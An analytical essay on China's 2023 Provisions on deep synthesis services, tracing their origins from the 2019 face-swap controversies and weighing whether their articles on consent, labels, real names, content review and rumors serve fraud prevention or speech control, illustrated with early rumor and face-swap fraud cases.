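# China's deep synthesis rules: fraud prevention or control of rumor and speech?

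## How face-swap apps led to a national rule, 2019–2022

China's national rules on AI-generated media, the Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services (the Provisions), came into force on 10 January 2023. Their history gives a first indication of whether they mainly protect people from fraud and impersonation or mainly extend the state's control over what people say online.

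"Deep synthesis" is the regulators' term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It is broader than "deepfake", which usually means a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. The word "deepfake" comes from the username of a Reddit poster who used AI in late 2017 to put the faces of female celebrities onto the bodies of performers in pornographic films. Deepfake fraud is when a criminal uses AI to imitate someone's face or voice to get at money or an account. In Chinese official usage, a "rumor" is false or unverified information that people spread in public, whether or not it cheats anyone of money.

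The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), founded in 2014, drafted the Provisions. It is both a Communist Party organ and a government agency. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes online content as the CAC's central mission from the start, though it has since moved into cybersecurity and data. Like other Chinese technology regulators, it often rushes out a rule when a new problem appears, then issues another to fill the gaps. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls this approach "vertical and iterative", where "vertical" means that each rule covers one family of applications. The Provisions therefore built on earlier rules, and officials gave reasons for most of those rules.

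### A face swap and a clause in the Civil Code

In February 2019 a user called "Face Change Bro" posted altered clips from a 1994 television series, *The Legend of the Condor Heroes*, on the video site Bilibili. The face of Yang Mi, a mainland star, replaced that of the Hong Kong actress Athena Chu. Sixth Tone's *Chinese 'Deepfake' Creator Says Videos Meant to Educate Public* dates the clips to mid-February, while *'Face-changed' images cause stir online* (Zhang, 2019) gives 25 February. The creator, who gave only the surname Xiao, soon took them down and said they were a warning about the technology. A hashtag about that statement drew more than 240 million views on Weibo, the microblogging site.

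The complaints were about who may use a person's face. Sixth Tone reported that Yang Mi's official fan club called the videos an infringement of privacy and feared more harassment of women. Other users argued over copyright and actors' incomes. The worry about women was well founded. That July, *China's deepfake celebrity porn culture stirs debate about artificial intelligence use* (Chen, 2019) described sellers who would put a female celebrity's face into a pornographic video for less than one US dollar.

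China's legislature was drafting a Civil Code, and on 20 April 2019 it took up a revised section on personality rights, which include a person's rights over their own likeness. The new text barred people from using technology to distort someone's picture or mimic their voice. This is the most private remedy in this history, since it gives a claim to the person in the picture, but the official justification was broader. Shen Chunyao, a senior legislator quoted in *Altering faces via AI deepfake may be outlawed* (Cao, 2019), said that "some authorities" had asked for the prohibitions because misuse of AI damages portrait rights and "also harms national security and the public interest".

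In the same article, Jue Ao, a security specialist at Alibaba, described a case from November 2017 in which hackers obtained driver's license data on nearly 100 people and used it to commit fraud with the help of 3D synthesis software. The technique was already known in 2019, but the legislators did not mention it in the explanation that Cao reported.

The clause also wasn't binding yet. According to NPC Observer's *2020 NPC Session*, the legislature assembled the complete draft Code only in December 2019 and sent it to the 2020 session for a final vote, so Sheehan's date of June 2019 for the clause's formal adoption is too early. When the next scandal broke, China still had no rule in force that explicitly covered deepfakes.

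### Zao and the rules of November 2019

Zao, an app from the social networking company Momo, appeared on 30 August 2019. A user uploaded a selfie and saw their own face on a film star's body. Within days it was the most-downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store, and people had read the user agreement, which gave the company a free, permanent and worldwide right to use their photos and the resulting videos. Momo dropped the clause that Sunday, as TechNode's *WeChat blocks deep fake app Zao amid data collection concerns* (2019) reported.

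Users also feared that a leak of Zao's face data could let thieves empty their accounts, because many Chinese payments already relied on facial recognition. Alipay, the payment service, responded that no face-swapping tool, however sophisticated, could deceive its system, and that insurers would cover any loss in full. The crime users feared resembles what is now called deepfake fraud, although today's scams more often target a relative or colleague of the person being impersonated than a payment system.

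Fraud entered an official statement when the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and the technology industry, summoned Momo. The ministry told the company to follow the law on personal data, assess the security of new technologies and prevent its platforms from being used for internet fraud, as China Daily's *Experts* (2019) reported. CGTN's *Deepfake app ZAO incurs inquiry from Beijing* (2019) attributes the talks to the CAC, but the post it quotes on telecom fraud is MIIT's, and Caixin Global's *Face Swap App Zao Apologizes for User Confusion and Promises Data Protection* (2019) also names MIIT.

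On 29 November 2019, the CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator published rules for online audio and video services. Sheehan thinks they were probably a "slapdash response" to the outcry over Zao. The rules (Cyberspace Administration of China, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定*, 2019) ban content that violates a person's likeness or privacy and include a general duty to keep data secure. If they were a response to Zao, it is odd that they do not deal with what had angered its users most, the terms on which an app may take and keep somebody's face.

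What it does contain is an early version of much of the later regime:

- Providers must check users' real identities, by identity card or phone number for example, before letting them publish.
- Anyone who uses deep learning or virtual reality to make or spread "non-real" audio or video must label it conspicuously. If a provider finds such material without a label, it must stop transmitting it until the label is there.
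- Nobody may use these technologies to make or spread fake news.
- Providers must install tools that detect illegal and non-real material, and must delete banned content and report it to the authorities.
- When users spread rumors with AI-made images, audio or video, providers must refute the rumors and file the details with the authorities.

A label on a face swap can protect both the viewer and the person whose face is used, whatever the deceiver's motive. The fake-news ban is harder to read as protection against impersonation. The rules do not define "fake news", and AFP's *China bans 'fake news' created with AI, bots* (2019) noted that people use the phrase for anything from a mistake to a parody. The sentence after the ban makes its purpose somewhat clearer, because it requires anyone who reposts audiovisual news to take it from outlets within a range that the state prescribes. This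 requirement restricts who may supply the news, even when the footage is genuine.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published answers to reporters' questions with the rules, and they are the best evidence of what it meant the rules to do. In *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就〈网络音视频信息服务管理规定〉答记者问* (2019), an unnamed official first cites the size of the audience, 759 million people for online video alone, along with the spread of illegal and harmful information and violations of people's rights. The official then says that deepfakes concentrate and magnify these risks, and that people could use them to endanger national security, undermine social stability, disrupt public order or infringe the lawful rights of others. "Political security" is among the things the official says are at stake. The official does not mention fraud, payments or Zao.

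The official's answer mentioned political security but not fraud, which MIIT had raised publicly less than three months earlier. The most likely explanation is that the CAC knew about the fraud risk and considered it another agency's responsibility. The omission is limited evidence, however, because official answers of this kind tend to be formulaic and "the lawful rights of others" is broad enough to include protection from fraud.

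### From "deepfake" to "deep synthesis"

The CAC had meanwhile begun a more thorough effort. In early 2019 it asked an industry alliance, led in practice by a think tank under MIIT, to set up a technical committee on AI and online content. The committee chose three topics for its first year: recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, and "content security", which mostly meant using AI to find illegal material. It collected examples of software for making and detecting deepfakes and began drafting ways to evaluate the detectors, but the pandemic then slowed all of the committee's work.

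Tencent used the pause to promote a more favorable view of the technology. The company owns WeChat, streaming platforms, a film studio and a large games business, all of which stood to gain from AI-generated media and to lose from a harsh deepfake law. Cheng Mingxia, assistant dean of its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, had already told China Daily that Zao's terms were highly controversial but that the app "seems to really make people happy". In May 2020 the institute published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a new name for the whole field. It argued that the term was neutral, whereas calling all AI-generated content "deepfakes" was unscientific and stigmatized the technology. The institute acknowledged that fraud, misinformation and election interference were real threats, but asked governments not to rush.

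According to Sheehan, the phrase "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before. It did not immediately replace the word for deepfakes, which the party's Central Committee still used in its December 2020 outline of legal work for the next five years. The clause, which AASTOCKS's *中共中央制定完善对网络直播、自媒体等业态规范管理办法* relayed from the state news agency Xinhua, comes under laws on online information services. It calls for rules on live-streaming, self-published media and question-and-answer communities, and on new technologies such as recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The party thus put deepfakes on its agenda alongside things that affect what people read and watch. Sheehan also sees this as a success for the CAC, which had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both technologies.

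The CAC's draft, published on 28 January 2022, replaced the term "deepfake" with "deep synthesis". The word "deepfake" appeared only in an accompanying article, which explained that the CAC was answering the Central Committee's call. Nobody outside the process knows exactly how the term came to change. Tencent's lobbyists may have pushed for "deep synthesis", or the drafters may just have picked it up.

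The new name probably had a drawback for Tencent. Its researchers had described far more than face swaps to show how many harmless uses the technology had, and the drafters adopted that broad scope along with the name. The rule covered AI-written text and even ordinary image enhancement. Sheehan cautions that the regulators may have planned a broad rule anyway, and that its breadth may have made it milder.

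Extending the rule to text matters a good deal to the question of fraud and speech, because it brought in a large class of material that has little to do with anyone's likeness. A rule limited to synthetic faces and voices would have stayed fairly close to impersonation, whatever its drafters intended. But an AI-written article about a flood or a factory closure can be false, and therefore a rumor, without imitating anybody.

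### What the history shows about motive

Sheehan writes that the "initial spark" for the Provisions, as for the rules on recommendation algorithms, was the party-state's concern about the creation and spread of online content. This is in some tension with Sheehan's other claim, that deepfakes "first arose as a threat to citizen privacy" and likeness rights, whereas recommendation algorithms threatened the content environment from the start.

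The record for 2019 favors the second claim as an account of how the issue began. The party's displeasure with recommendation algorithms is well documented. In September 2017, the website of the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, attacked the news app Toutiao three days in a row for letting software choose the news. No comparable criticism of deepfakes preceded Face Change Bro. The first state-media article on deepfakes, in August 2018, reported on an American military research project to detect fake videos, and later articles also relied heavily on American research. Two viral face swaps and the annoyance of fans and app users made deepfakes an issue in China.

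The first claim is more convincing as an account of how the CAC treated the issue. The committee's choice of topics, the answers to reporters, the fake-news ban and the clause in the outline all suggest a focus on online content. Sheehan's earlier paper more bluntly calls information control "a central goal" of the Provisions and of the rules before and after them.

The public outcry was more than a pretext, though. The CAC responds to public anger more readily than most Chinese regulators, which Sheehan attributes to its job of monitoring and censoring online discussion. The clearest case followed a 2020 magazine exposé on how algorithms pushed delivery riders to run red lights. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the article was the reason the rules protect such workers, a subject far from the CAC's usual work. The agency can therefore take up a grievance in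 earnest, but it is a content regulator. When people complained about stolen faces in 2019, it used the tools it had, which were identity checks, content review, deletion and the refutation of rumors. That can explain most of the November rules even if no one at the CAC was indifferent to the complaints.

Nobody inside the drafting agency championed fraud prevention in this way. In 2019 the concern about fraud came from a payment company, a security specialist and MIIT, and neither MIIT nor the police signed the November rules. MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which oversees the police, both signed the final Provisions on 25 November 2022. The purpose clause in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022) still lists socialist values, national security, the public interest and lawful rights, but does not mention fraud. Yet a new signatory can change a text.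 Sheehan believes that the market regulator's signature on the recommendation rules brought in their clause against monopolies, and the MPS, which investigates fraud, might have been expected to want an addition of its own.

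## What the rules require and how they were first judged, 2022–2023

Article 7 of the final text requires every provider to set up, among other management systems, one for preventing "telecommunication network fraud", the official term for phone and online scams. The draft of January 2022, which the CAC issued alone, had no such requirement. The MPS may have asked for it, or the drafters may just have brought the text into line with a law against such fraud that the legislature passed in September 2022.

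The phrase is the only reference to fraud in the 25 articles of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), and no article explains what the system must do. A company offering voice cloning cannot tell from Article 7 whether it should block certain scripts, warn the people its users imitate, or just write a policy.

### Consent, labels and logs

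The other articles that protect people from impersonation are more specific. Article 14 covers providers that let users edit faces or voices, as well as "technical supporters", the firms that supply providers with technology. Both must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and get that person's separate consent. The companies do not have to get consent themselves or check that users did. Early coverage often missed this. Quartz, for example, reported that companies themselves have to get consent before making a deepfake.

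Article 17 requires a visible label wherever a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that imitate a human, synthetic or imitated voices, face generation and face swaps, realistic immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly changes content. For services not on the list, the provider only has to offer users a way to add a label. The Labeling Measures of 2025 refer to the Article 17 list.

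Article 16 covers everything a service produces, whether or not it is misleading. The provider must embed a mark that does not interfere with use, and must keep logs. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical means to delete, alter or hide either kind of label. These rules are useful against impersonation because swindlers have a reason to remove labels, and investigators can use the logs. The logs are equally useful for identifying the author of unwelcome speech.

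Article 9 keeps the 2019 requirement that users verify their real names before publishing. This, too, can serve both to prevent fraud and to control speech. Sheehan counts it among the provisions against misuse, and it does make impersonators easier to find. It also means that nobody can lawfully use these services to criticize an official in public without the provider knowing who they are.

### Political direction, review and rumors

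Article 4 requires services to "adhere to the correct political direction, public opinion orientation, and values trends". This does not obviously protect anyone from scams. Article 6 is more mixed. It forbids using deep synthesis to harm the lawful rights of others, which covers victims of fraud and people whose faces are used without permission, but it also forbids using it to harm the nation's image or disturb economic or social order.

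Article 10, which covers much of the daily work, requires providers to review users' inputs and the resulting outputs, using software or human reviewers. They must also keep a database of features for recognizing "illegal and negative" information. According to Sheehan, the CAC's content rules of December 2019 sort online material into positive, negative and illegal, where "negative" means discouraged but not banned. The review therefore covers some lawful material. When providers find either illegal or negative material, they must deal with it, keep records and report to the cyberspace authorities, and they can restrict or close the user's account. A reviewer could catch an investment scam or a pornographic face swap this way, but Article 10 does not give these priority over political material.

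Under Article 11, the 2019 duty to refute rumors and report them to the authorities also covers AI-written text. A prompt correction could help the targets of a scam, and Article 12 also helps them by requiring a channel for complaints. The same channel must take appeals from users, presumably including those whose work a provider has removed.

### What "fake news information" means

Article 6 also bans making or spreading "fake news information", which is narrower than "fake news" in English. The CAC's rules for online news define news information as reports and comments on politics, the economy, military and foreign affairs and other public matters, and on sudden incidents (*Internet News Information Service Management Regulations*, 2017, translated by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy). The Provisions don't define the term, but the same agency wrote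 both texts and very likely meant the same thing. An invented story about a flood would count, but one about an actor's marriage probably would not.

Anyone who offers news in this sense to the public needs a permit, whether they use a website, a blog, a chat service or a live stream. Only news organizations and bodies controlled by a news or propaganda department can get permission to gather it, and private capital may not take part. Commercial sites can still repost news, but only from sources the state specifies.

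The CAC publishes a list of those sources. The version in force when the Provisions came out dates from October 2021. China Media Project (2021) counted 1,356 outlets on it; Shen, in the *South China Morning Post*, gave 1,358, nearly four times as many as before. The CAC dropped Caixin, which many readers consider one of China's most credible news organizations, from that version. The practical loss was smaller than it looks because Caixin already restricted reposting and kept much of its work behind a paywall. According to Lingua Sinica's *Whitelist Wipeout*, the next update, in 2025, left out *Sanlian Life Weekly* after the magazine published sensitive investigations, including one on flooding in Beijing.

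Article 6 applies this system to AI-made news of every kind, as the 2019 rules already did to audiovisual news. This protects the public against one kind of impersonation, since a site cannot lawfully repost an invented bulletin read by a fake anchor. But whether a site may repost news depends on its source, not its accuracy. A site could repost a state broadcaster's bulletin with a synthetic presenter, but not an accurate Caixin report read by a synthetic voice.

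### The algorithm registry

Article 19 requires providers to file with the algorithm registry, a CAC database introduced with the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". They must file within ten working days of launch. Technical supporters must file as well.

The public part of a filing is a short, nontechnical description. Sheehan found from screenshots in the CAC's user manual that the agency privately asks for much more, including the datasets behind the algorithm, whether the input contains biometric data, and a security self-assessment. At first, it was unclear how much use the CAC could make of this information. In one meeting with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, CAC officials reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that the company's staff resorted to metaphors.

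The earliest public call for such a registry that Sheehan found came in 2016 from the legal scholar Liu Deliang, after a student died following a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. Liu wanted to know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money, so the idea did not start with censorship. The registry has since moved some way from Liu's aim. In 2023 regulators began to withhold acceptance of filings for generative AI until they were satisfied with the model, which made a filing close to a license. A draft standard from that October would allow less than 4 percent objectionable content in each training dataset and require acceptable output on more than 90 percent of prompts about sensitive subjects such as ideology, politics, race and gender.

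Article 19 is poorly suited to preventing fraud because its trigger is a service's capacity for social mobilization. Fraudsters could ruin several families with a face-swapping tool that has a few hundred users and no such capacity. Article 20, which requires a security assessment before providers launch new products or functions, has the same trigger. Article 15 is better suited to fraud because it requires an assessment of any tool that generates or edits faces or voices, however small its audience. It also covers tools for objects and scenes that might involve national security or the nation's image, so the same article applies to both an imitation of someone's grandmother and a fake picture of a warship.

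### What changed after the draft

The final text came ten months after the draft and is stricter in some respects and looser in others. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022) gives the draft text.

| Subject | Draft, January 2022 | Final text, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| False content | Ban on "false information", in a list of prohibited content | Ban on "fake news information"; reposts of AI-made news only from approved sources |
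| Fraud | No mention in the articles | Providers must have a fraud-prevention system |
| Image of the nation | No mention | Ban on harming it; security assessment for tools that might involve it |
| "Correct political direction" | Binds providers and users | Binds the provision of services |
| Visible labels | Required for all listed services; providers must stop unlabeled content | Required only where the public might be misled; no duty to stop unlabeled content; ban on removing labels |
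| Registry | Providers in general | Providers that can sway opinion, and technical supporters |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; civil liability for harm | Penalties under other laws, heavier where consequences are serious |

The change from "false information" to "fake news information" partly narrowed the ban. The draft's list ended with other content "prohibited by laws and regulations", so it may have covered only falsehoods that were already illegal, while the final ban on fake news has no such qualifier. Article 11 also still provides for refuting and reporting false information that isn't news. The clearest gain for speech is in Article 4, which no longer requires ordinary users to keep to the correct political direction.

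People at risk of impersonation gained the fraud-prevention system and the ban on removing labels. They lost the protection of a duty to stop unlabeled content, although the 2019 rules still imposed that duty for audio and video. They also lost a sentence that made violators liable to anyone they harmed, which probably matters less because victims can sue under the Civil Code anyway.

Article 22, the penalties article, now sets no penalties of its own. It refers violations by providers and technical supporters to "relevant laws and administrative regulations", minor public-order offenses to the police, and crimes to the criminal law. The severity of the Provisions therefore depends on which other law the authorities apply.

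### One video, two purposes

Suppose a user asks a Chinese app for a fake video of a city's mayor speaking. In one version, the mayor boasts about a bridge that has just collapsed, the caption calls the video satire, and the app's label stays on. In the other, the mayor recommends a nonexistent investment scheme, and the user wants to steal people's savings.

Until a video of the mayor leaves the app, the provider must treat a satirist and a swindler almost identically. It verifies the user, reviews the script and the result, embeds a mark, keeps a log and adds a visible label. It also prompts the user to get the mayor's consent. This is harder on the satirist, since the swindler will ignore the prompt. A satirist who takes it seriously has to ask the mayor, because Article 14 has no exception for satire or public figures.

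The label does the satirist little harm, but it ruins the swindle, so the swindler has to remove it, which violates Article 18. The fraud-prevention system in Article 7 and the criminal law on fraud, which applies through Article 22, also concern only the swindler's video.

Articles 6, 10 and 11 do not distinguish the fake investment video from the satire. The fake investment plainly harms other people's rights, but the satire could harm the nation's image or disturb social order, and a mock announcement about a collapsed bridge is, read literally, a false report on public affairs. None of these articles requires that anyone believed the video or lost anything by it, and the label is no defense. A cautious provider would refute the joke, record it and report its author. Its filters would probably catch the joke first, since a mayor's name next to a collapsed bridge is more suspicious than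 a mayor praising a local investment.

The rules let the authorities and the provider decide whether to punish the satirist, and the provider has little reason to take a risk on a user's behalf.

### The first reactions

The CAC's argument for the rules had changed since 2019, when its official did not mention fraud. Its note on the draft, which DigiChina reproduces in Chinese, gives the party leadership's instructions as the first reason for the rules. The second is that criminals were using deep synthesis to spread illegal information, damage reputations and impersonate people in order to defraud them. The announcement of the final text repeated the second reason almost word for word, as the quotations in The Diplomat (2023) show. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, gave the example of a victim in Wenzhou, surnamed Chen, who had lost nearly 50,000 yuan to criminals who generated a friend's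 face.

There is no reason to think the CAC invented its concern about fraud, since the requirements for consent, labels and logs are all relevant to it. But the draft rules it published in January 2022 had no article on fraud, even though the CAC listed fraud among its reasons that same day. The final version covers fraud in a few words in a list, while the duties concerning content are much more detailed.

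In *New deepfake regulations in China are a tool for social stability*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Hine and Floridi (2022) argued that the draft would make platforms more responsible for preserving social stability, at a potential cost to online freedoms, and that the Communist Party was preparing to protect itself against the threats of new technologies. The first point also holds for the final text, where Articles 7, 10 and 11 put the work on providers. Their worry about freedom still applies, although the rules affecting it have changed. The final text is easier on users in Article 4 but tougher on news in Article 6, and it adds a duty to report illegal and negative content to the authorities, which the draft's article on content review did not have.

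Some journalists went further. Quartz wrote that the other side of keeping society stable was "essentially censorship" and expected an end to deepfakes of Xi Jinping as Winnie the Pooh, the cartoon bear to which Chinese internet users have long compared the president. Tech Monitor thought that someone who made such an image could now go to prison. The Provisions create no crime and set no prison term, so any sentence would have to come from an existing law. But Quartz's prediction seems sound as far as what providers would allow, because Article 6 bans harm to the nation's image and Article 10 requires providers to look for it.

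Other observers welcomed the labels. The Diplomat acknowledged misgivings about free speech but saw a need to identify AI-made content, and suggested that labeling would allow the safe use of deepfakes in comedy and satire. That is a good argument for labels in general, but under these rules a labeled joke must still pass the content review. *How China's New Deepfake Rules Restrict Synthetic Media* (2023) described the rules more accurately when it warned that officials could use specious accusations of misuse to force the removal of valid commentary. Pan Zhigeng, a Chinese AI academic interviewed by Global Times, expected the rules to restrain illegal acts and serve as a warning to criminals. That is plausible for people who use a registered app under their own names, but less so for a criminal who runs the software at home, because the Provisions apply to internet services.

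Graham Webster, who runs DigiChina, took a more patient view. In *Should A.I.-generated deepfakes be labeled?*, Mollman (2023) quotes him arguing that other countries can learn from China's early attempt despite its different political system and aims, and reports that he expects outsiders to see how such rules work in practice. They will see only part of this, because providers must report illegal content and rumors to the authorities, but no article requires anyone to publish how many reports concerned fraud and how many concerned speech.

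## Early rumor and fraud cases, and whether the rules could have stopped them

The first police cases after the Provisions took effect are a more practical test of the rules than the text alone. Two began within a week of each other in April 2023. In Gansu province, a man used ChatGPT to write a false report of a fatal train crash. In the city of Fuzhou, a businessman sent 4.3 million yuan (about $612,000) to a criminal who had impersonated a friend on a video call.

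### Hong's train crash

On 25 April, internet police in Kongtong, a district of Pingliang, noticed an article on Baidu's blogging platform, Baijiahao, claiming that a train had killed nine people in the district. Other versions placed the crash in other Gansu cities, including Lanzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Chinese Man Uses ChatGPT To Create Fake News, Arrested* (2023). The police traced the articles to a man surnamed Hong, who ran an online media company, and detained him on 5 May.

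Hong told them that he had given ChatGPT elements of popular news stories from the past few years and had it write many variations, because Baijiahao checks for duplicate articles. The clicks earned him some money. The death toll may have been based on a real accident, since a train accident in Gansu killed nine people in 2021, as The Deep Dive's *China Arrests Man Over Release of ChatGPT-Generated Fake News* points out.

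Reports agree on roughly 15,000 clicks but differ on the number of accounts. The best-supported figure is 21, which appears in Sixth Tone and CGTN's *China makes first arrest of man using ChatGPT* (2023) and fits the "more than 20" in Zheng's *ChatGPT*. The Deep Dive gives 25, crediting Reuters. "Arrest", the word in most headlines, is a little strong. The police said they had taken "criminal coercive measures", which Hamilton's *China arrests ChatGPT user for creating a fake news story* (2023) explains as temporary limits on a suspect's freedom.

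### Guo's video call

On 20 April a man surnamed Guo, the legal representative of a technology company, answered a WeChat video call from someone who looked and sounded like a friend. The caller said he was bidding on a project in another city and wanted to pay a 4.3-million-yuan deposit through Guo's company account. He promised to send Guo the money first, then sent a screenshot of a bank transfer. Guo made two payments, then phoned his real friend and learned that he had never called. Guo later said he had let his guard down because he had checked the face and voice, and because nobody had asked him for a loan.

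The receiving account was at a bank in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, so the Fuzhou police contacted their colleagues there. With the bank's help, they stopped about 3.37 million yuan, according to China Daily's *Police warn of AI fraud after man duped by 'friend'* (2023). The other 931,600 yuan was already gone. Yicai Global called that money unrecoverable, but China Daily reported a day later that the police were still trying to get it back.

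The usual summary, that a scammer took 4.3 million yuan in ten minutes, therefore gives the amount Guo sent. He lost less than a quarter of that. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning and Scam Ads Lead to Financial Harm* (2026), an automated digest of news reports, repeats the summary three years later for what is almost certainly the same case, and does not mention that most of the money was recovered.

### What the Provisions could have done

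Hong used ChatGPT, which China blocks but people can reach through a virtual private network. The police did not explain how he reached it. No provider with duties under the Provisions reviewed his prompts or kept a log for the Chinese police.

China Daily's account of the Guo case does not name the software. It could have been a registered Chinese app, but a criminal had easier options. *“AI换脸诈骗潮”来了* (2023), a newspaper report from June, found sellers offering face-swap packages through social media accounts and other private channels, mostly for 2,000 to 3,000 yuan. Some packages worked on live video. Mature open-source programs were also available.

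A label on the screen during the call would probably have saved Guo, but a swindler can avoid this by choosing a tool that doesn't add one. Even if Hong had used a Chinese chatbot that labeled its output, he could have copied the article into Baijiahao without the notice. Copying the text also usually leaves behind any marker in the file's data. Article 18 forbids removing labels, but Hong was already violating the ban on fake news.

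Real-name records did not prevent either act. Hong published through accounts that he "had acquired", according to Semafor's *China makes first known arrest over using ChatGPT to spread fake news* (2023), so the names on file may have belonged to other people. The police still traced the accounts to his company within about ten days, but any help the records gave them came after his posts had received 15,000 clicks.

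On Guo's side, verification may even have helped the criminal. A police expert quoted in *视频确认了 钱还是被骗了* (2023), a newspaper compilation of material from Xinhua, said such a scam requires many pictures of the friend's face, recordings of the friend's voice, knowledge of the two people's relationship, and the friend's stolen WeChat account. If Guo's caller had stolen the account, it was verified under the friend's identity, which made the call more convincing.

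Even if both tools had been registered, content review would have been more likely to catch Hong's request for an article about nine deaths than the call in which Guo heard about a bid deposit. To recognize the call as fraud, a reviewer would have had to know that the speaker was impersonating someone. Review would similarly have been more likely to catch one of the mayor's two videos than the other.

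### The laws on rumors

Hamilton called Hong's detention "one of the first enforcement actions" under the new rules, and other reports did the same. According to Semafor, the police had acknowledged only that Hong seemed to be the first person detained since the rules took effect. The charge was "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", under Article 293 of the Criminal Law, which predates the Provisions by decades.

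The China Project's *China makes first ChatGPT-related arrest for fake news* gives the maximum sentence as ten years and describes the charge as a catch-all that the authorities have traditionally used against dissidents. Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law interviewed for the article, thinks the offense is less vague than its reputation suggests, because it requires one of four conditions, such as a disturbance in a public place. But the authorities often treat the internet as a public place, and Clarke says they have prosecuted people for true news and for critical opinions about leaders.

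In 2015 the legislature added a narrower rumor offense to the Criminal Law. Article 291-1 covers people who invent a danger, epidemic, disaster or police emergency and spread it online, or who knowingly spread someone else's invention, if this seriously disturbs social order. The maximum sentence is usually three years in prison, or seven if the consequences are serious. An invented train crash seems to fit this offense better, and it is unclear why the police chose the broader one.

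In lesser cases, the police can use the public-order law to impose fines and short detention without a trial. The rumor offense, which was in Article 25 until the end of 2025, carried five to ten days' detention and a possible fine of up to 500 yuan, with lighter penalties in minor cases. The Yunnan Earthquake Agency's *男子编造地震伤亡虚假信息博流量* (2025) reports that police fined a Yunnan man 300 yuan after he falsely posted in October 2025 that an earthquake had killed four people and injured 24. Like Hong, he wanted clicks, but the police treated Hong's fabrication as a crime.

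A revised public-order law took effect on 1 January 2026, the first major revision since 2006, according to Xinhua's *China revises public security administrative penalty law* (2025). The rumor offense is now in Article 29. NPC Observer's *June–August 2025* (2025) notes that the vagueness of certain offenses was among the broader issues in the revision.

None of these offenses depends on AI. Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, told The China Project that Hong would have been treated the same way if he had made up the story himself, since such content was always illegal. Clarke thought the technology mattered in one respect. Hong could have rewritten the story a hundred times by hand, or paid a hundred people to do it, but ChatGPT made it possible to get past Baijiahao's checks with little effort or expense. This is a fair argument for some rule about AI-written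 text, though in this case the rule could not be applied to ChatGPT.

Hong is an awkward example for critics of the rules, because he appears to have invented deaths for money, and few people would defend that as political speech. But the same charge can be used just as easily against someone who reports a real accident before officials confirm it. The same month, censors removed posts about a deadly fire at a Beijing hospital, and state-approved outlets did not report it for hours. During such a delay, readers can't easily tell an invented disaster from a real one that officials have not yet confirmed.

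### The law on fraud

The National People's Congress's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) took effect on 1 December 2022, 40 days before the Provisions. It covers the use of telecom or network technology to take property remotely by fraud. It does not mention AI, and it applied to Guo's caller whether or not the face was synthetic.

Most of its duties concern the things a scammer needs besides a convincing story:

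- Banks and payment companies must watch for suspicious transactions and take precautions, which can include delaying a payment (Article 18).
- The police ministry must set up systems to stop payments immediately, freeze funds and return them, and banks must cooperate (Article 20).
- App distributors must verify who developed an app and what it does (Article 23).
- Nobody may trade or lend phone cards, bank accounts or internet accounts (Article 31).

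A fraudster whose act falls short of a crime faces 10 to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to ten times the proceeds. Internet companies that neglect their duties can be fined up to 5 million yuan. Article 7 of the Provisions contains no comparable penalties.

The kind of stop-payment procedure that Article 20 describes saved 78 percent of Guo's money. Bank records were also key in a similar case in the eastern city of Jinan, where a man surnamed Feng sent 300,000 yuan after a seven-second video call from a supposed relative. The police traced the bank card to a purchase at a gold shop in Guangdong and caught six suspects, according to China Daily's *《孤注一掷》热映* (2023). The six had divided up jobs such as buying gold and moving money, and the police suspected them of assisting the crime.

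The fraud law restricts people too. It requires real names for messaging and live-streaming and lets the authorities stop some people from leaving the country. But its definition of fraud requires someone to take property, so a false or unwelcome statement alone is not fraud. If a bank or platform restricts someone's account on suspicion, that person must also get reasons and a way to appeal.

### How common is face-swap fraud?

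After the Guo case, the claim that AI fraud was "breaking out across the country" spread on Chinese social media. The police denied it, and in June 2023 they put the number of such cases nationwide at fewer than ten, though they thought the trend deserved close attention. The magazine article *为何AI诈骗成功率那么高* (陈, 2023) reported a clear rise in both cases and losses that year. In it, Xiao Zihao, a co-founder of the AI security company RealAI, attributed the rise to better and more widely available technology. The two accounts are compatible, since cases can rise from almost none and still be very few.

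On 10 August 2023 the MPS announced that police had solved 79 cases and arrested 515 people in a special campaign against face-swap fraud, according to Xinhua's *Chinese police arrest 515 suspects for deep-fake fraud* (2023). That is more than six arrests per case, which suggests organized groups. Xinhua's *China solves nearly 400,000 telecom, online fraud cases in 2023* (2024) reported that the ministry counted 391,000 solved cases of all telecom and online fraud from January to November 2023. The ratio between the two counts is about one face-swap case to 5,000 fraud cases.

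That ratio is only a rough guide. The period behind the 79 cases is uncertain because the Chinese text of China Daily's bilingual report puts them in 2020, while the English text gives "since 2020". The figure also comes from a briefing about stolen personal data. Global Times' *Chinese police close 36,000 personal information violation cases in 3 yrs* (2023) shows that officials there also discussed criminals who defeat face-recognition checks, and some of the 79 cases may be of that kind. This could explain how fewer than ten cases in June became 79 in August. Both totals also count solved cases, and a victim or an officer may never realize that a face was synthetic. Even if the police had missed nine face-swap cases for every one they solved, and had missed no other frauds, the share would still be about 0.2 percent.

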